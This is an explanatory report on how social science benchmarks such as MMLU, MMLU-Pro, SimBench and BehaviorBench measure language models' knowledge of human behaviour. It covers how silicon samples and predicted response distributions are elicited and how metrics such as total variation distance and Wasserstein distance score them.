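# How well language models understand people and society, as measured by social science benchmarks

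## What do these benchmarks measure, and how are they scored?

A language model is a computer system that learns, from large amounts of text, to predict and produce text. Much of that text is about people, and researchers want to know how much a model learns from it about human behaviour. Their main tool is the social science benchmark, a fixed set of tasks about human behaviour or society, with a standard for scoring a model's answers. Some benchmarks are exams in psychology or economics. In others, a model has to predict how people in a country answered a survey question, whether a message changed people's minds, what a particular person chose in a game, or what a character in a story believes.

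The scores are easy to misread because a percentage means something different in each kind of test. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests twenty models on twelve tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, answered 95.6% of the questions from an economics contest correctly. Given only a person's demographic details, such as age, gender and race, the same model correctly predicted that person's answer to a personality question 30.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because a good student can work out the one correct answer to an economics question, while a stranger's age, gender and race don't give anyone enough information to work out whether she enjoys parties.

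### Five abilities, five kinds of right answer

Huang and colleagues write human behaviour as a conditional probability:

p(y | x, c; K)

This is the probability of a behaviour y, given a person x, a context c and background knowledge K. Suppose a stranger has ten dollars to share and offers a woman two of them. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Her choice to accept or refuse is y, and the information about her in the prompt is x. The rules and the size of the offer make up c, and K includes the finding that people often turn down offers they consider insulting. The formula is useful because the main kinds of social science test each require the model to work out a different part of it.

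Exams test K. The score is accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's answer matches the exam key. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MMLU benchmark, counts as social science the subjects that "examine human behavior and society", from economics and psychology to security studies. A model can know all of this material and still predict y poorly.

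Predicting a population means predicting y for many people at once, so the right answer is a response distribution, the share of a group who choose each possible answer or action. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers. One of its questions describes a train that will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill two. A model does well if it gives the percentage of people who said they would divert the train, regardless of whether that is the right thing to do. A model that confidently gives the majority's answer fails to account for the people who answered differently.

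A third ability is predicting the effect of an intervention. Researchers show one group a message, a price or a warning, leave a comparison group alone, and measure the difference in the outcome. The model has to predict this difference, called the treatment effect. In the notation, x stays the same on average and c changes. A model can predict treatment effects well and population averages badly, or the reverse. Suppose average support for a policy is 3.0 on a five-point scale without a message and 3.2 with it. A model that predicts 3.6 and 3.8 gets the treatment effect exactly right, though both averages are 0.6 too high. A model that predicts 3.10 and 3.05 is close on both averages but wrongly predicts that the message lowers support. Scores on population benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of this ability. SimBench leaves out several well-known collections of experiments because their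 treatment conditions were too complex for its format. In BehaviorBench's formula, c can stand for an intervention, but none of the benchmark's twelve tasks compares a treated group with an untreated one.

When the target is one individual, the right answer is what that person said or did. The difficulty depends on how much information about the person the model gets. BehaviorBench has three versions of the same personality survey. In one, the model sees only the person's demographics. In another, it sees their earlier answers, and in the third, it sees 49 of their 50 answers and must fill in the missing one. Researchers take this further with digital twins, which are models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person. Unlike an exam's answer key, a person's answers can change when someone asks the same question twice, so even a perfect model can't get a perfect score.

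Finally, some benchmarks test theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants, feels or intends. These tests run the formula backwards, inferring something about the person from behaviour and context. Most use short stories. For example, Ben leaves his phone on the kitchen table and goes out, and while he is away his sister puts it in a drawer. Where will Ben look first? The right answer, the table, comes from the story key, which the test's author fixes in advance. This makes scoring clean, but it also lets a model pass by recognising a familiar plot. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) cites work in which GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, passed theory-of-mind tasks and then failed when a researcher varied the stories. BehaviorBench also has backwards tasks, but they concern lasting traits. In one, the model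 infers someone's age from personality scores, and the key is the person's reported age.

| Ability | Part of the formula | What counts as right | Usual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing social science | K | Exam key | Accuracy |
| Predicting a population | y across many people | Response distribution | Total variation distance, SimBench score, Wasserstein distance |
| Predicting an intervention's effect | Change in y when c changes | Measured treatment effect | Correlation, squared error |
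| Predicting an individual | y for one x | The person's own answer | Accuracy, mean absolute error |
| Inferring a mental state | x, from y and c | Story key | Accuracy |

BehaviorBench divides the field slightly differently, into four capabilities, and one of them, tested by a strategic task, has no row in the table. In this task, the model plays for itself against recorded human players. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Winning depends partly on predicting what the others will pick, so the task draws on population prediction. But the score is the share of games won, which also reflects skill at the game.

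### From exams to simulated participants

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested what GPT-3 and its contemporaries knew, using 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from practice exams and other free sources. Each prompt ended with the word "Answer:", and the researchers counted whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability as its choice. Each question had one correct answer. Models did not have to predict what share of people would choose each option.

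That changed in the second half of 2022, when two groups independently began to use models as simulated participants, prompting them to answer as a described person or group would. Aher and colleagues, who first posted their paper that August, reran four classic studies with invented participants who differed only in title and surname. In one prompt, Ms. Olson had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and the model filled in her verdict. Larger models reproduced the main findings of three of the studies: one on offers of money like the one described above, one on sentences that trip readers up, and Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which an experimenter tells participants to give another person electric shocks.

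The simulation failed in the fourth study, which asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's answers scatter widely around the truth, but with the newer models, most simulated participants gave exactly 660 degrees centigrade. That answer is correct, but it is a very poor prediction of what people say. Aher and colleagues called this fault "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful.

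Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, followed in September with surveys. For each real respondent in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, they wrote a short first-person backstory covering things like race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. GPT-3 then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...", and the researchers recorded the probability of each candidate's name. They called the result a silicon sample. The reasoning behind it is a weighted average:

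P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The text on the internet over-represents some kinds of people, so a model's default picture of the electorate will be skewed. Argyle and colleagues took the mix of backstories from the real survey and used the model only to predict votes from those backstories. This corrects the mix of people, but not any errors in how the model links backstory to vote.

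For 2016, GPT-3 gave an average probability of 0.432 of voting for Donald Trump, against 0.477 in the survey. For 2020, an election held after its training data ended, the figures were 0.472 and 0.412. For individual respondents, the candidate GPT-3 rated more likely matched the reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases across three elections. The match was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents. The backstories in the prompts stated each person's party, which largely revealed how a strong Republican, for example, would vote. In another test from the same paper, this one without fixed options, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

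Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) brought the idea to economics in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always acts rationally. The paper proposes *Homo silicus*, a model that researchers can give money, information and political views and then put into a situation. In one study, a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of people in the original 1986 survey called this unfair or very unfair. In the current version of the paper, GPT-4 judges the price rise while playing characters from socialist to libertarian, and the left-leaning characters always condemn it. Horton and colleagues treat such simulations as a kind of economic theory, useful for finding ideas that researchers must then test on people.

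Other researchers have been quicker to treat simulated participants as data. The paper by Argyle and colleagues had more than 1,300 citations by the time of *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), but results since then have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found good agreement with humans for some outcomes and distorted pictures of groups and cultures for others. These differences come partly from the models and partly from how researchers get predictions out of them.

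### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

An exam needs one letter from the model. A population test needs a whole distribution, and there are three common ways to obtain it.

A model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt ends where an answer belongs, researchers can read the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" directly. Argyle and colleagues did this with candidates' names. The method takes little compute and is in principle exact, because, as Aher and colleagues point out, these probabilities equal the shares one would get from infinitely many simulated participants. This is true only if the answer is the next thing the model writes. If the model reasons first, no single next-token probability shows how likely it is to reach each answer. Some companies also do not reveal token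 probabilities.

Researchers can also ask a model to state percentages directly. Hu and colleagues told each model that it was a group of people with certain shared characteristics, and asked it to "estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option", in whole numbers that add up to 100.

With repeated sampling, researchers ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Horton and colleagues collected 100 answers for every combination of price and political character, with the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, set to 1. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, which is more unanimous than any real group of a hundred conservatives or socialists. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a variant called Semantic Similarity Rating, which lets the model reply in free text and converts each reply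 into a position on a rating scale by comparing it with reference statements. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, it ranked people's intentions to buy with about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. Asking thousands of times is also slow. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of generating simulated respondents with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and found that the quick way was at least as accurate, though both differed noticeably from real samples.

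The three methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the number in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the odds. The same pattern held for opinions. Measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1, GPT-4's error was 0.55 with token probabilities, 0.28 with a run of 30 simulated answers and 0.23 with stated percentages. Giving every option equal probability would have produced an error of 0.36, so GPT-4 looked worse than that baseline with token probabilities and clearly better with stated percentages.

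Huang and colleagues found that the gap between repeated sampling and stated percentages remains in models newer than those of 2024. In single-round economic games, with all choices converted to a 0 to 100 scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average distance from the human distribution was 21.3 points when it was sampled repeatedly and 5.4 when it stated the distribution. Centaur, a model further trained on psychology experiments, did better when sampled (16.9 points) than when it stated the distribution (32.3). Models that do well by one method tend to do well by the other, but the rank correlation (0.51) is low enough that a leaderboard can change with the method.

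The scoring method also depends on the kind of model. A base model has been trained only on raw text, while a post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Nearly everything the public uses is post-trained. Because the further training tends to concentrate the token probabilities on one or two options, Hu and colleagues use token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for post-trained ones. Stated percentages gave better scores for every post-trained model they tried, often by a wide margin. The choice is defensible because it shows each kind of model at its best, but it means that any comparison of base and post-trained models on SimBench also compares two scoring methods.

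A model's stated percentages can also differ from how it answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three open models to predict how particular groups answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability, which is the one the model would give. So a model may state that most Egyptians would choose B, but choose A whenever it plays an Egyptian. The paper calls the stated version knowledge and the token version behaviour, and proposes a weighted mix of the two. In a wider test on six models, the mix raised agreement with the model's most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the error against real people also grew from 28.8% to 33.8%.

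Whether a model needs to reproduce the right mix of answers when it responds in character depends on how it will be used. Someone forecasting a poll can ask the model for percentages and ignore what it would say in character. Someone filling a simulated town with a thousand model-driven residents depends on what the model says and does in character, however well it knows the percentages. A benchmark that scores stated percentages will overstate how realistic that town is.

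### Scoring a predicted distribution

Suppose 60% of people choose the first of three answers, 30% the second and 10% the third, and a model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%. The model has the order right but the percentages wrong, so how good the prediction is depends on which of these the benchmark scores.

The simplest measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

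TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

P is the human distribution and Q is the model's. The differences here are 20, 15 and 5 points, which add up to 40, and half of that is 20 points, or 0.20. This means that a fifth of the simulated people would have to change their answer to match the real ones. Hu and colleagues prefer this measure to some better-known ones partly because it is always finite. Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose.

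A distance of 0.20 is hard to judge by itself, so the SimBench score compares it with the distance of U, a uniform guess that gives each answer the same probability:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

The uniform guess is off by 26.7, 3.3 and 23.3 points, which add up to 53.3 and give a distance of 0.267. The model's error is three-quarters of this, so its score is 25. A score of 100 means a perfect match, 0 means the model did no better than the uniform guess, and a negative score means it did worse. A model that scores 40 still makes 60% of the error of someone who knows nothing about the question.

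Total variation distance does not depend on the order of the answers. If the three answers are "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", then mistaking agreement for neutrality should count for less than mistaking it for disagreement. Wasserstein distance reflects this by measuring how far, on average, probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. When answers are one step apart, it is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals. After the first and second answers, the running totals are 60% and 90% for the humans and 80% and 95% for the model, so the distance is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 steps.

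Here are four predictions for the same question, with both kinds of score. The last column follows Liu and colleagues, who divide the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Prediction (people: 60/30/10) | TVD | SimBench score | Wasserstein distance | Liu and colleagues' alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45/35/20 | 0.15 | 44 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
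| 80/15/5 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Equal shares | 0.27 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.40 | −50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The same prediction can be reported as "87.5% alignment" or as "25 out of 100". Alignment scores are high for every prediction in the table because even a uniform guess gets 0.75. In the last row, a model that names the right majority answer with complete certainty scores far below the uniform guess on SimBench.

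Both measures can mislead when opinion is evenly divided. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, matched public opinion there when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text, because opinion there is spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's guesses. The SimBench score errs in the opposite direction, making a close prediction look poor. If people split 36/33/31 and a model predicts 40/32/28, every percentage is within four points, but the model scores −50 on that question because the uniform guess is even closer. Averaging over thousands of questions dilutes such cases, but a low score on a divisive topic is worth checking against the raw distances.

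Human data are noisy as well, because a few hundred respondents give only an estimate of what the whole population thinks, and a second sample would differ from the first. Huang and colleagues measured this noise by drawing new samples at random from their own respondents and calculating the Wasserstein distance between each new sample and the original. For the five-point personality questions, the distance was about 0.26 steps, so a model at that level has no room left to improve on this measure. *The threat of analytic flexibility* applies a related check by splitting the human respondents in two and testing how well the correlations in the first group predict those in the second. Silicon samples often matched that standard, and some beat it.

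### Scoring predictions about individuals

For predictions about individuals, the usual measure apart from accuracy is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the predicted and true values. BehaviorBench uses it for choices in games, personality scores and age.

A model can lower its mean absolute error by predicting a middle value for everyone. Suppose five players can each give away between 0 and 100 points, and they give 0, 0, 50, 50 and 100. A model that predicts 50 for every player has a mean absolute error of 30. A second model predicts 50, 100, 0, 50 and 0. It gets the mix of generous and selfish players exactly right, so its Wasserstein distance is zero, but it is wrong about four of the five players, and its mean absolute error is 60. The first model is twice as good at predicting individuals but much worse at describing the population, because it predicts that everyone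 gives half.

The first model shows what researchers call variance compression, which means that its predictions for different people vary less than the people's actual answers do. Huang and colleagues measure this by dividing the standard deviation of a model's predictions by that of the human answers. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions are as spread out as the human answers. The general-purpose models among their top performers had ratios of 0.53 to 0.70.

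### Scoring predicted effects

Treatment effects are measured in different units, such as points on a scale, dollars given or minutes spent. To compare them, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome and report it in SD units. If a message raises support from 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale and the SD is 1, the effect is 0.2 SD units. A five-point rise on a 100-point scale with an SD of 25 is also 0.2 SD units. Errors can be converted the same way, and Huang and colleagues do this for the difference between a model's average and the human average.

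The most commonly quoted score for predicted effects is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line together. It doesn't depend on the scale of either set, so it can be high even when the predicted effects are much too large or too small. Suppose three interventions have true effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 SD units, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the predictions are off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the squared errors add up to 0.14 (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09). Predicting no effect for any of the interventions would give the same total.

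If every prediction is b times the true effect, the total squared error is (b − 1)² times the error of predicting zero. A model that doubles every effect therefore has the same squared error as one that predicts zero, and a model that triples every effect has four times as much. Adding a constant to every prediction also leaves the correlation unchanged. Predictions of −0.2, −0.1 and 0 correlate perfectly with the true effects here, but they imply that two helpful interventions do harm and the best one does nothing.

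The same caution applies outside experiments. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a study in which adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, on questions from the European Social Survey. The model got better at telling which countries score higher than others, but a correlation doesn't show whether it got any country's average right.

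The correlation is still useful when only the ranking matters. A charity choosing one of three draft messages to send can use the model with the doubled effects, because it always ranks the best message first. The doubling is also easy to correct if real results from similar experiments are available, since comparing them with the predictions reveals that the predictions are twice too high and can be halved. Without such results, there is no way to know the factor. A government weighing whether an effect justifies its cost would then be using an estimate twice the real benefit, even though the model's correlation is perfect.

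## How well do models answer social science exam questions?

The best models now answer more than 90% of questions correctly on the standard academic exams. This is near the limit of what those exams can measure, partly because some of the official answers are wrong.

### What the exam asks

MMLU has twelve social science subjects. The three economics subjects are high school microeconomics, high school macroeconomics and econometrics (the statistical study of economic data). Two cover psychology, at high school and professional level. High school government, US foreign policy and security studies cover politics. The other four are sociology, geography, human sexuality and public relations.

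University students collected the questions. The high school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. The professional psychology questions come from practice material for the licensing exam for psychologists in the US and Canada. Hendrycks and colleagues included psychology because they thought it might be especially important for "a nuanced understanding of humans". They added security studies to find the limits of what a model learns from its training text.

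One sociology question asks which of four sayings best fits differential association theory, the theory that people learn crime from the company they keep, much as they learn anything else. The correct answer is the saying about jumping off a bridge because all your friends did. The wrong options are well chosen. For example, "If the door is closed, try the window" sounds like a rival theory, that people turn to crime when legitimate routes to success are blocked. To answer correctly, a student has to know the theory and recognise it in everyday language, but doesn't have to know whether it is true.

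Other questions have little to do with people. An econometrics item gives the equation

yₜ = 0.2 + 0.4yₜ₋₁ + uₜ

and asks for the average of y, where u is random noise that averages zero. In the long run the average m has to satisfy m = 0.2 + 0.4m, so m is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. This is algebra, and it counts towards the social science score as much as the question about crime does.

Some questions about people don't count towards the social science score. Hendrycks and colleagues put marketing and human ageing under "other", and moral scenarios, which test whether a model can predict common moral intuitions about everyday acts, under the humanities. The models of 2020 did little better than chance on the moral scenarios, but this didn't affect their social science scores.

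### From half marks to retirement

In 2020, GPT-3 answered 50.4% of the social science questions correctly, where guessing would have got 25%. This was its best result among the exam's four subject groups, well above its 36.7% in science and mathematics. Its best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on question-answering datasets, scored higher in social science, at 56.6%. Paid online workers without special training got 34.5% on the whole exam. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, using the scores of top test-takers where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere.

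By 2024 the leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave this as a reason to replace it with *MMLU-Pro*. They removed trivial and ambiguous questions, added harder ones, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which lowers the expected score for guessing to about 10%. For a while the new exam separated models much better. Two OpenAI models that were one point apart on MMLU were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

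MMLU-Pro also covers a narrower range of social science than MMLU. Of its 12,032 questions, 844 are on economics and 798 on psychology, about 14% in total. Sociology and politics no longer have separate categories. Nearly half of the economics questions are new, and the sources Wang and colleagues list for new questions are collections of science and mathematics problems. The economics section may therefore require more calculation than MMLU's.

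MMLU-Pro also soon became too easy to separate the best models clearly. On Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard run by a company that tests models, Claude Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 92.38%. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had scored 74% or less. Only 3.3 points separated the top fifteen models, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. Part of the progress since GPT-3 comes from the way researchers give the exam. In 2020 the model had to answer with a letter immediately, while Vals AI lets it reason step by step first. Wang and colleagues found that this reasoning improved results on MMLU-Pro by about 20%.

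The Vals AI figure is an equally weighted average of 14 subject scores, so it reveals little about performance in social science. A model that scored 95% in thirteen subjects and 58% in psychology would average about 92.4%. Leading models are unlikely to be that uneven, but the average can't rule it out. The subject scores are also less precise than the average. On the 798 psychology questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% could score about two points higher or lower by chance. Most gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard are much smaller than that.

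### Wrong and disputed answers

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Some questions were unclear or had garbled options. Others had no correct option, several correct options, or an answer key that marked the wrong one. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of the whole exam is faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with 57% of the checked questions faulty. In the social sciences, more than 10% of the public relations questions were faulty. Most of the econometrics questions were sound, though one refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

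Because of these faults, a model that answers every question correctly won't get a perfect score. If the key is wrong on 3% of the questions, the model will score 97%, and it can only score higher by giving wrong answers that happen to match the key. So once models score above 90%, the exam's mistakes may account for part of the gap between their scores and 100%. Wang and colleagues had experts check the questions in MMLU-Pro, which should help, but many of those questions come from MMLU.

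The effect of faulty questions on individual scores is easy to overstate, however. Gema and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 91% on human sexuality overall but only 43% on the questions without faults, and they present the drop as evidence of how much the errors matter. The two scores don't support this, because even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every faulty question, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty to produce them. The overall score came from an outside leaderboard, so something else probably differed between the two tests. Perhaps the model refused to answer some questions about sex in one of them.

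An answer key can also be wrong because experts disagree, which proofreading can't fix. One MMLU question is about how corrupt people in Ethiopia thought their political parties were in 2013. Gema and colleagues found that one well-known source supported the official answer and another contradicted it. A careful researcher would report both figures and explain how each survey was done, but a model gets credit only for choosing the official answer.

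Questions about theories often avoid this problem by asking what a theory claims, as the sociology item does, but questions about practice can't. A professional psychology item asks what is most likely to bring an immediate improvement in a child who hits others and tears up schoolbooks. The answer marked correct is a combination of rewards for good behaviour and mild punishment for bad behaviour. The word "immediate" makes this answer easier to defend, but it also excludes most of what parents and psychologists argue about, such as whether punishment does harm later. The item therefore doesn't test what a model would say about later harm, which a parent asking for advice will want to know about.

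### An exam about Western societies

MMLU's questions lean toward the United States and the West. Its subject list includes US foreign policy but no other country's, and the sample question on government is about James Madison's argument in the *Federalist* papers. *Global MMLU* (2024) measured this bias by tagging questions according to the knowledge they require. Across the whole exam, 28% of questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those, 86.5% concern Western culture (about a quarter of the entire exam) and 2.7% concern the Middle East. Among the questions on Asian cultures, 59% are about India, 17.9% about China and 17.9% about Japan.

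Gema and colleagues also found that many questions have an unstated American setting, a related problem that is harder to spot. The answers to the law and accounting questions, for example, are correct under US rules but may be wrong elsewhere. Assuming that an unnamed country is the United States helps a model on these questions, but can lead it to give wrong answers to someone who lives in Nairobi.

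Translating the exam doesn't solve this problem, because a question about James Madison still tests knowledge of the United States when it is asked in Swahili. A model could score 92% in every language and still know little about how most of the world's people live.

### What a near-perfect score is good for

A score above 90% suggests that a model knows the vocabulary, main theories and standard results of social science roughly as well as a strong student on an American course. It's reasonable to rely on such a model to explain what a theory claims or work out how a subsidy affects prices in a textbook market. *MMLU*, a short guide to the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, describes many of the questions as requiring recall of facts, application of definitions or light reasoning. Most homework and much office work require the same skills.

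The score doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a real case. Suppose a youth worker wants to know whether to split up a group of teenagers who shoplift together. Differential association theory suggests that she should, because the teenagers are learning from each other. But if they became friends because they already had similar habits, separating them will achieve little. To advise her, a model would have to weigh how much friends influence teenagers like these against how much such teenagers choose friends who are already like them, whereas the exam only requires it to match the theory with a saying.

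In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state a rule but fail to apply it. It could list the order of operations in arithmetic, starting with brackets, but it completed (1 + 1) × 2 with the answer 3. Current models don't make that mistake, but they can still fail to apply rules they know to harder material. In 2024, Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, and they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing knowledge.

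### Harder exams and open tasks

Some researchers have responded to saturated exams by writing harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, and early models got fewer than 10% right. Stanford HAI reports that leading models then gained 30 percentage points in a single year. Like MMLU-Pro's average, this score covers many fields, so the gain may not have come from social science. Each question must also still have one answer that experts accept, which excludes much of what social scientists argue about.

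The other response is to drop the answer key. Liu, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2026), in *Xpertbench*, asked professionals to write tasks from their own work, 1,346 in total, of which 116 are in the humanities and social sciences. The model writes a full answer, and a marking scheme breaks a good answer down into separate requirements, about 15 per task in this field. Each requirement has a weight from 1 to 10, and the score is the weight of the requirements met as a share of the total weight:

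S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the answer meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. If a task had only three requirements, with weights of 10, 10 and 2, an answer that missed one of the requirements weighted 10 would score 12/22, or 55%, while an answer that missed just the one weighted 2 would score 20/22, or 91%.

The results differ sharply from the exam results. The table compares models that appear in both places.

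| Model | MMLU-Pro, all subjects (Vals AI) | *Xpertbench*, humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 52.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score almost the same on the exam but differ by 26 points on the open tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest exam score of the six models but ranks third on the open tasks. The settings weren't identical, and at least the strongest models could search the web for the open tasks. Even so, the exam scores would help very little in choosing a model for research or policy writing.

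The 83% needs some caution as well. The published scores cover a subset of 245 tasks, and if that subset kept the proportions of the full set, only about 21 of them are in the humanities and social sciences. The answers are marked by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the lowest score in the table, with the help of an example that experts have marked. It agreed with human experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which means it agreed 76% of the time if there were no ties.

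It is also unclear how much social science the category contains. In its published example, the task is to write a script in which Confucius and Socrates debate life and death, with marks for symbolism and stage directions. The authors say the category mainly tests cultural interpretation. They also left out tasks that depended on subjective preference and kept those with clear criteria for success. This makes the marking fairer, but a sociologist's hardest problems often lack such criteria. The high scores are good evidence that models can write learned, well-organised prose to a detailed brief, but weaker evidence that a model could, say, judge whether a survey supports the conclusion a ministry draws from it.

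### The disciplines with few tests

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks. Its chapter on the humanities and social sciences has headings for law, intellectual property, education, psychology and finance, but none for economics, sociology or political science. Twelve of the 22 benchmarks in the chapter's summary table are about law or intellectual property.

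Psychology has five benchmarks, but they measure different things. CPsyExam is a conventional exam with 22,400 multiple-choice questions. CPsyCoun grades counselling conversations for qualities such as professionalism and safety, and PsychoBench gives psychological questionnaires to the model itself. Economics has more coverage than the survey's headings suggest, since it has its own section in MMLU-Pro and contest questions in BehaviorBench. Sociology and political science have the least coverage. In the general exams, they still appear mainly in a handful of MMLU subjects from 2020.

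In *BenCSSmark*, Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) argue that this neglect holds back both the models and the social sciences. They offer several explanations for it. Social scientists have never used shared benchmarks to track progress, so their datasets are scattered and in different formats. Computer scientists have concentrated on tasks with commercial uses, such as detecting hate speech. Social scientists also disagree about what terms like "populism" and "social class" mean, so two good studies may label the same text differently.

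The last of these is the most serious, because more funding or better file formats wouldn't remove it. One researcher wanted to know how many of the messages that French politicians receive online are hateful, merely critical or supportive. No existing tool separated these categories, so she had to build her own. Using a standard benchmark for "toxic" messages would have meant assuming an answer to the question she was studying.

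Chatelain and colleagues collected 27 French datasets from research projects to show what better tests might look like. In one, a model looks for promises of reform among 28,215 sentences from party manifestos. In another, it decides whether a speaker in a radio opinion piece is appealing to authority. These tasks are much closer to social scientists' daily work than exam questions are. For the datasets it labelled itself, the team kept each person's label as well as the agreed one, so that a test can account for how much people disagreed about a passage.

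The collection is limited to French, and most of it comes from newspapers, broadcasts and political speech. It is also closed for now because much of the material is under copyright or could identify people. This helps keep the answers out of training data but makes it hard for outside researchers to test the newest models on it.

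## Can models predict how a population answers or acts?

The best current models predict a population's answers much better than blind guessing, but only about as accurately as a random sample of a few dozen people. They also predict the average answer better than they predict how much people differ.

### The first large tests

The first large tests of this ability appeared in 2023. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. One question asks whether a household lives comfortably, just meets its basic expenses or can't meet them. According to *Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025), Santurkar's team mainly asked models for answers without describing any respondent, and these answers differed substantially from those of 60 US demographic groups. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers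 only modestly closer to that group's.

A prompt tests whether a model can predict a group's answers only if it describes that group. A model that gives liberal answers when the prompt describes no group may still accurately predict what conservatives would say.

Esin Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA, also in 2023. Their dataset records how people in each country answered, without a demographic breakdown, so it can test whether a model can predict differences between countries but not differences within a country, such as those between young and old people.

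### SimBench

Hu and colleagues combined both datasets with 18 others in SimBench. Some questions ask what people would do, such as whether they would divert the train. Others ask people to describe themselves, to judge something, such as how funny a joke is, or to solve a problem. For the problems, a model has to predict how many people get the answer wrong as well as how many get it right.

In 7,167 test cases, the model predicts the answers of everyone in a dataset. In another 6,343, from five large surveys, it predicts the answers of one subgroup, such as people aged 30 to 49. The participants live in more than 130 countries, but only 8 of the 20 datasets used representative samples. In some of the others, the population consists only of people who chose to take a personality test on a website.

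Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, the newest from spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, did best with 40.80 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, scored 34.52. Some small models scored below 0, which is worse than the uniform guess. On average, 19% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's simulated people would have had to change their answer to match the real ones, compared with 35% for the uniform guess.

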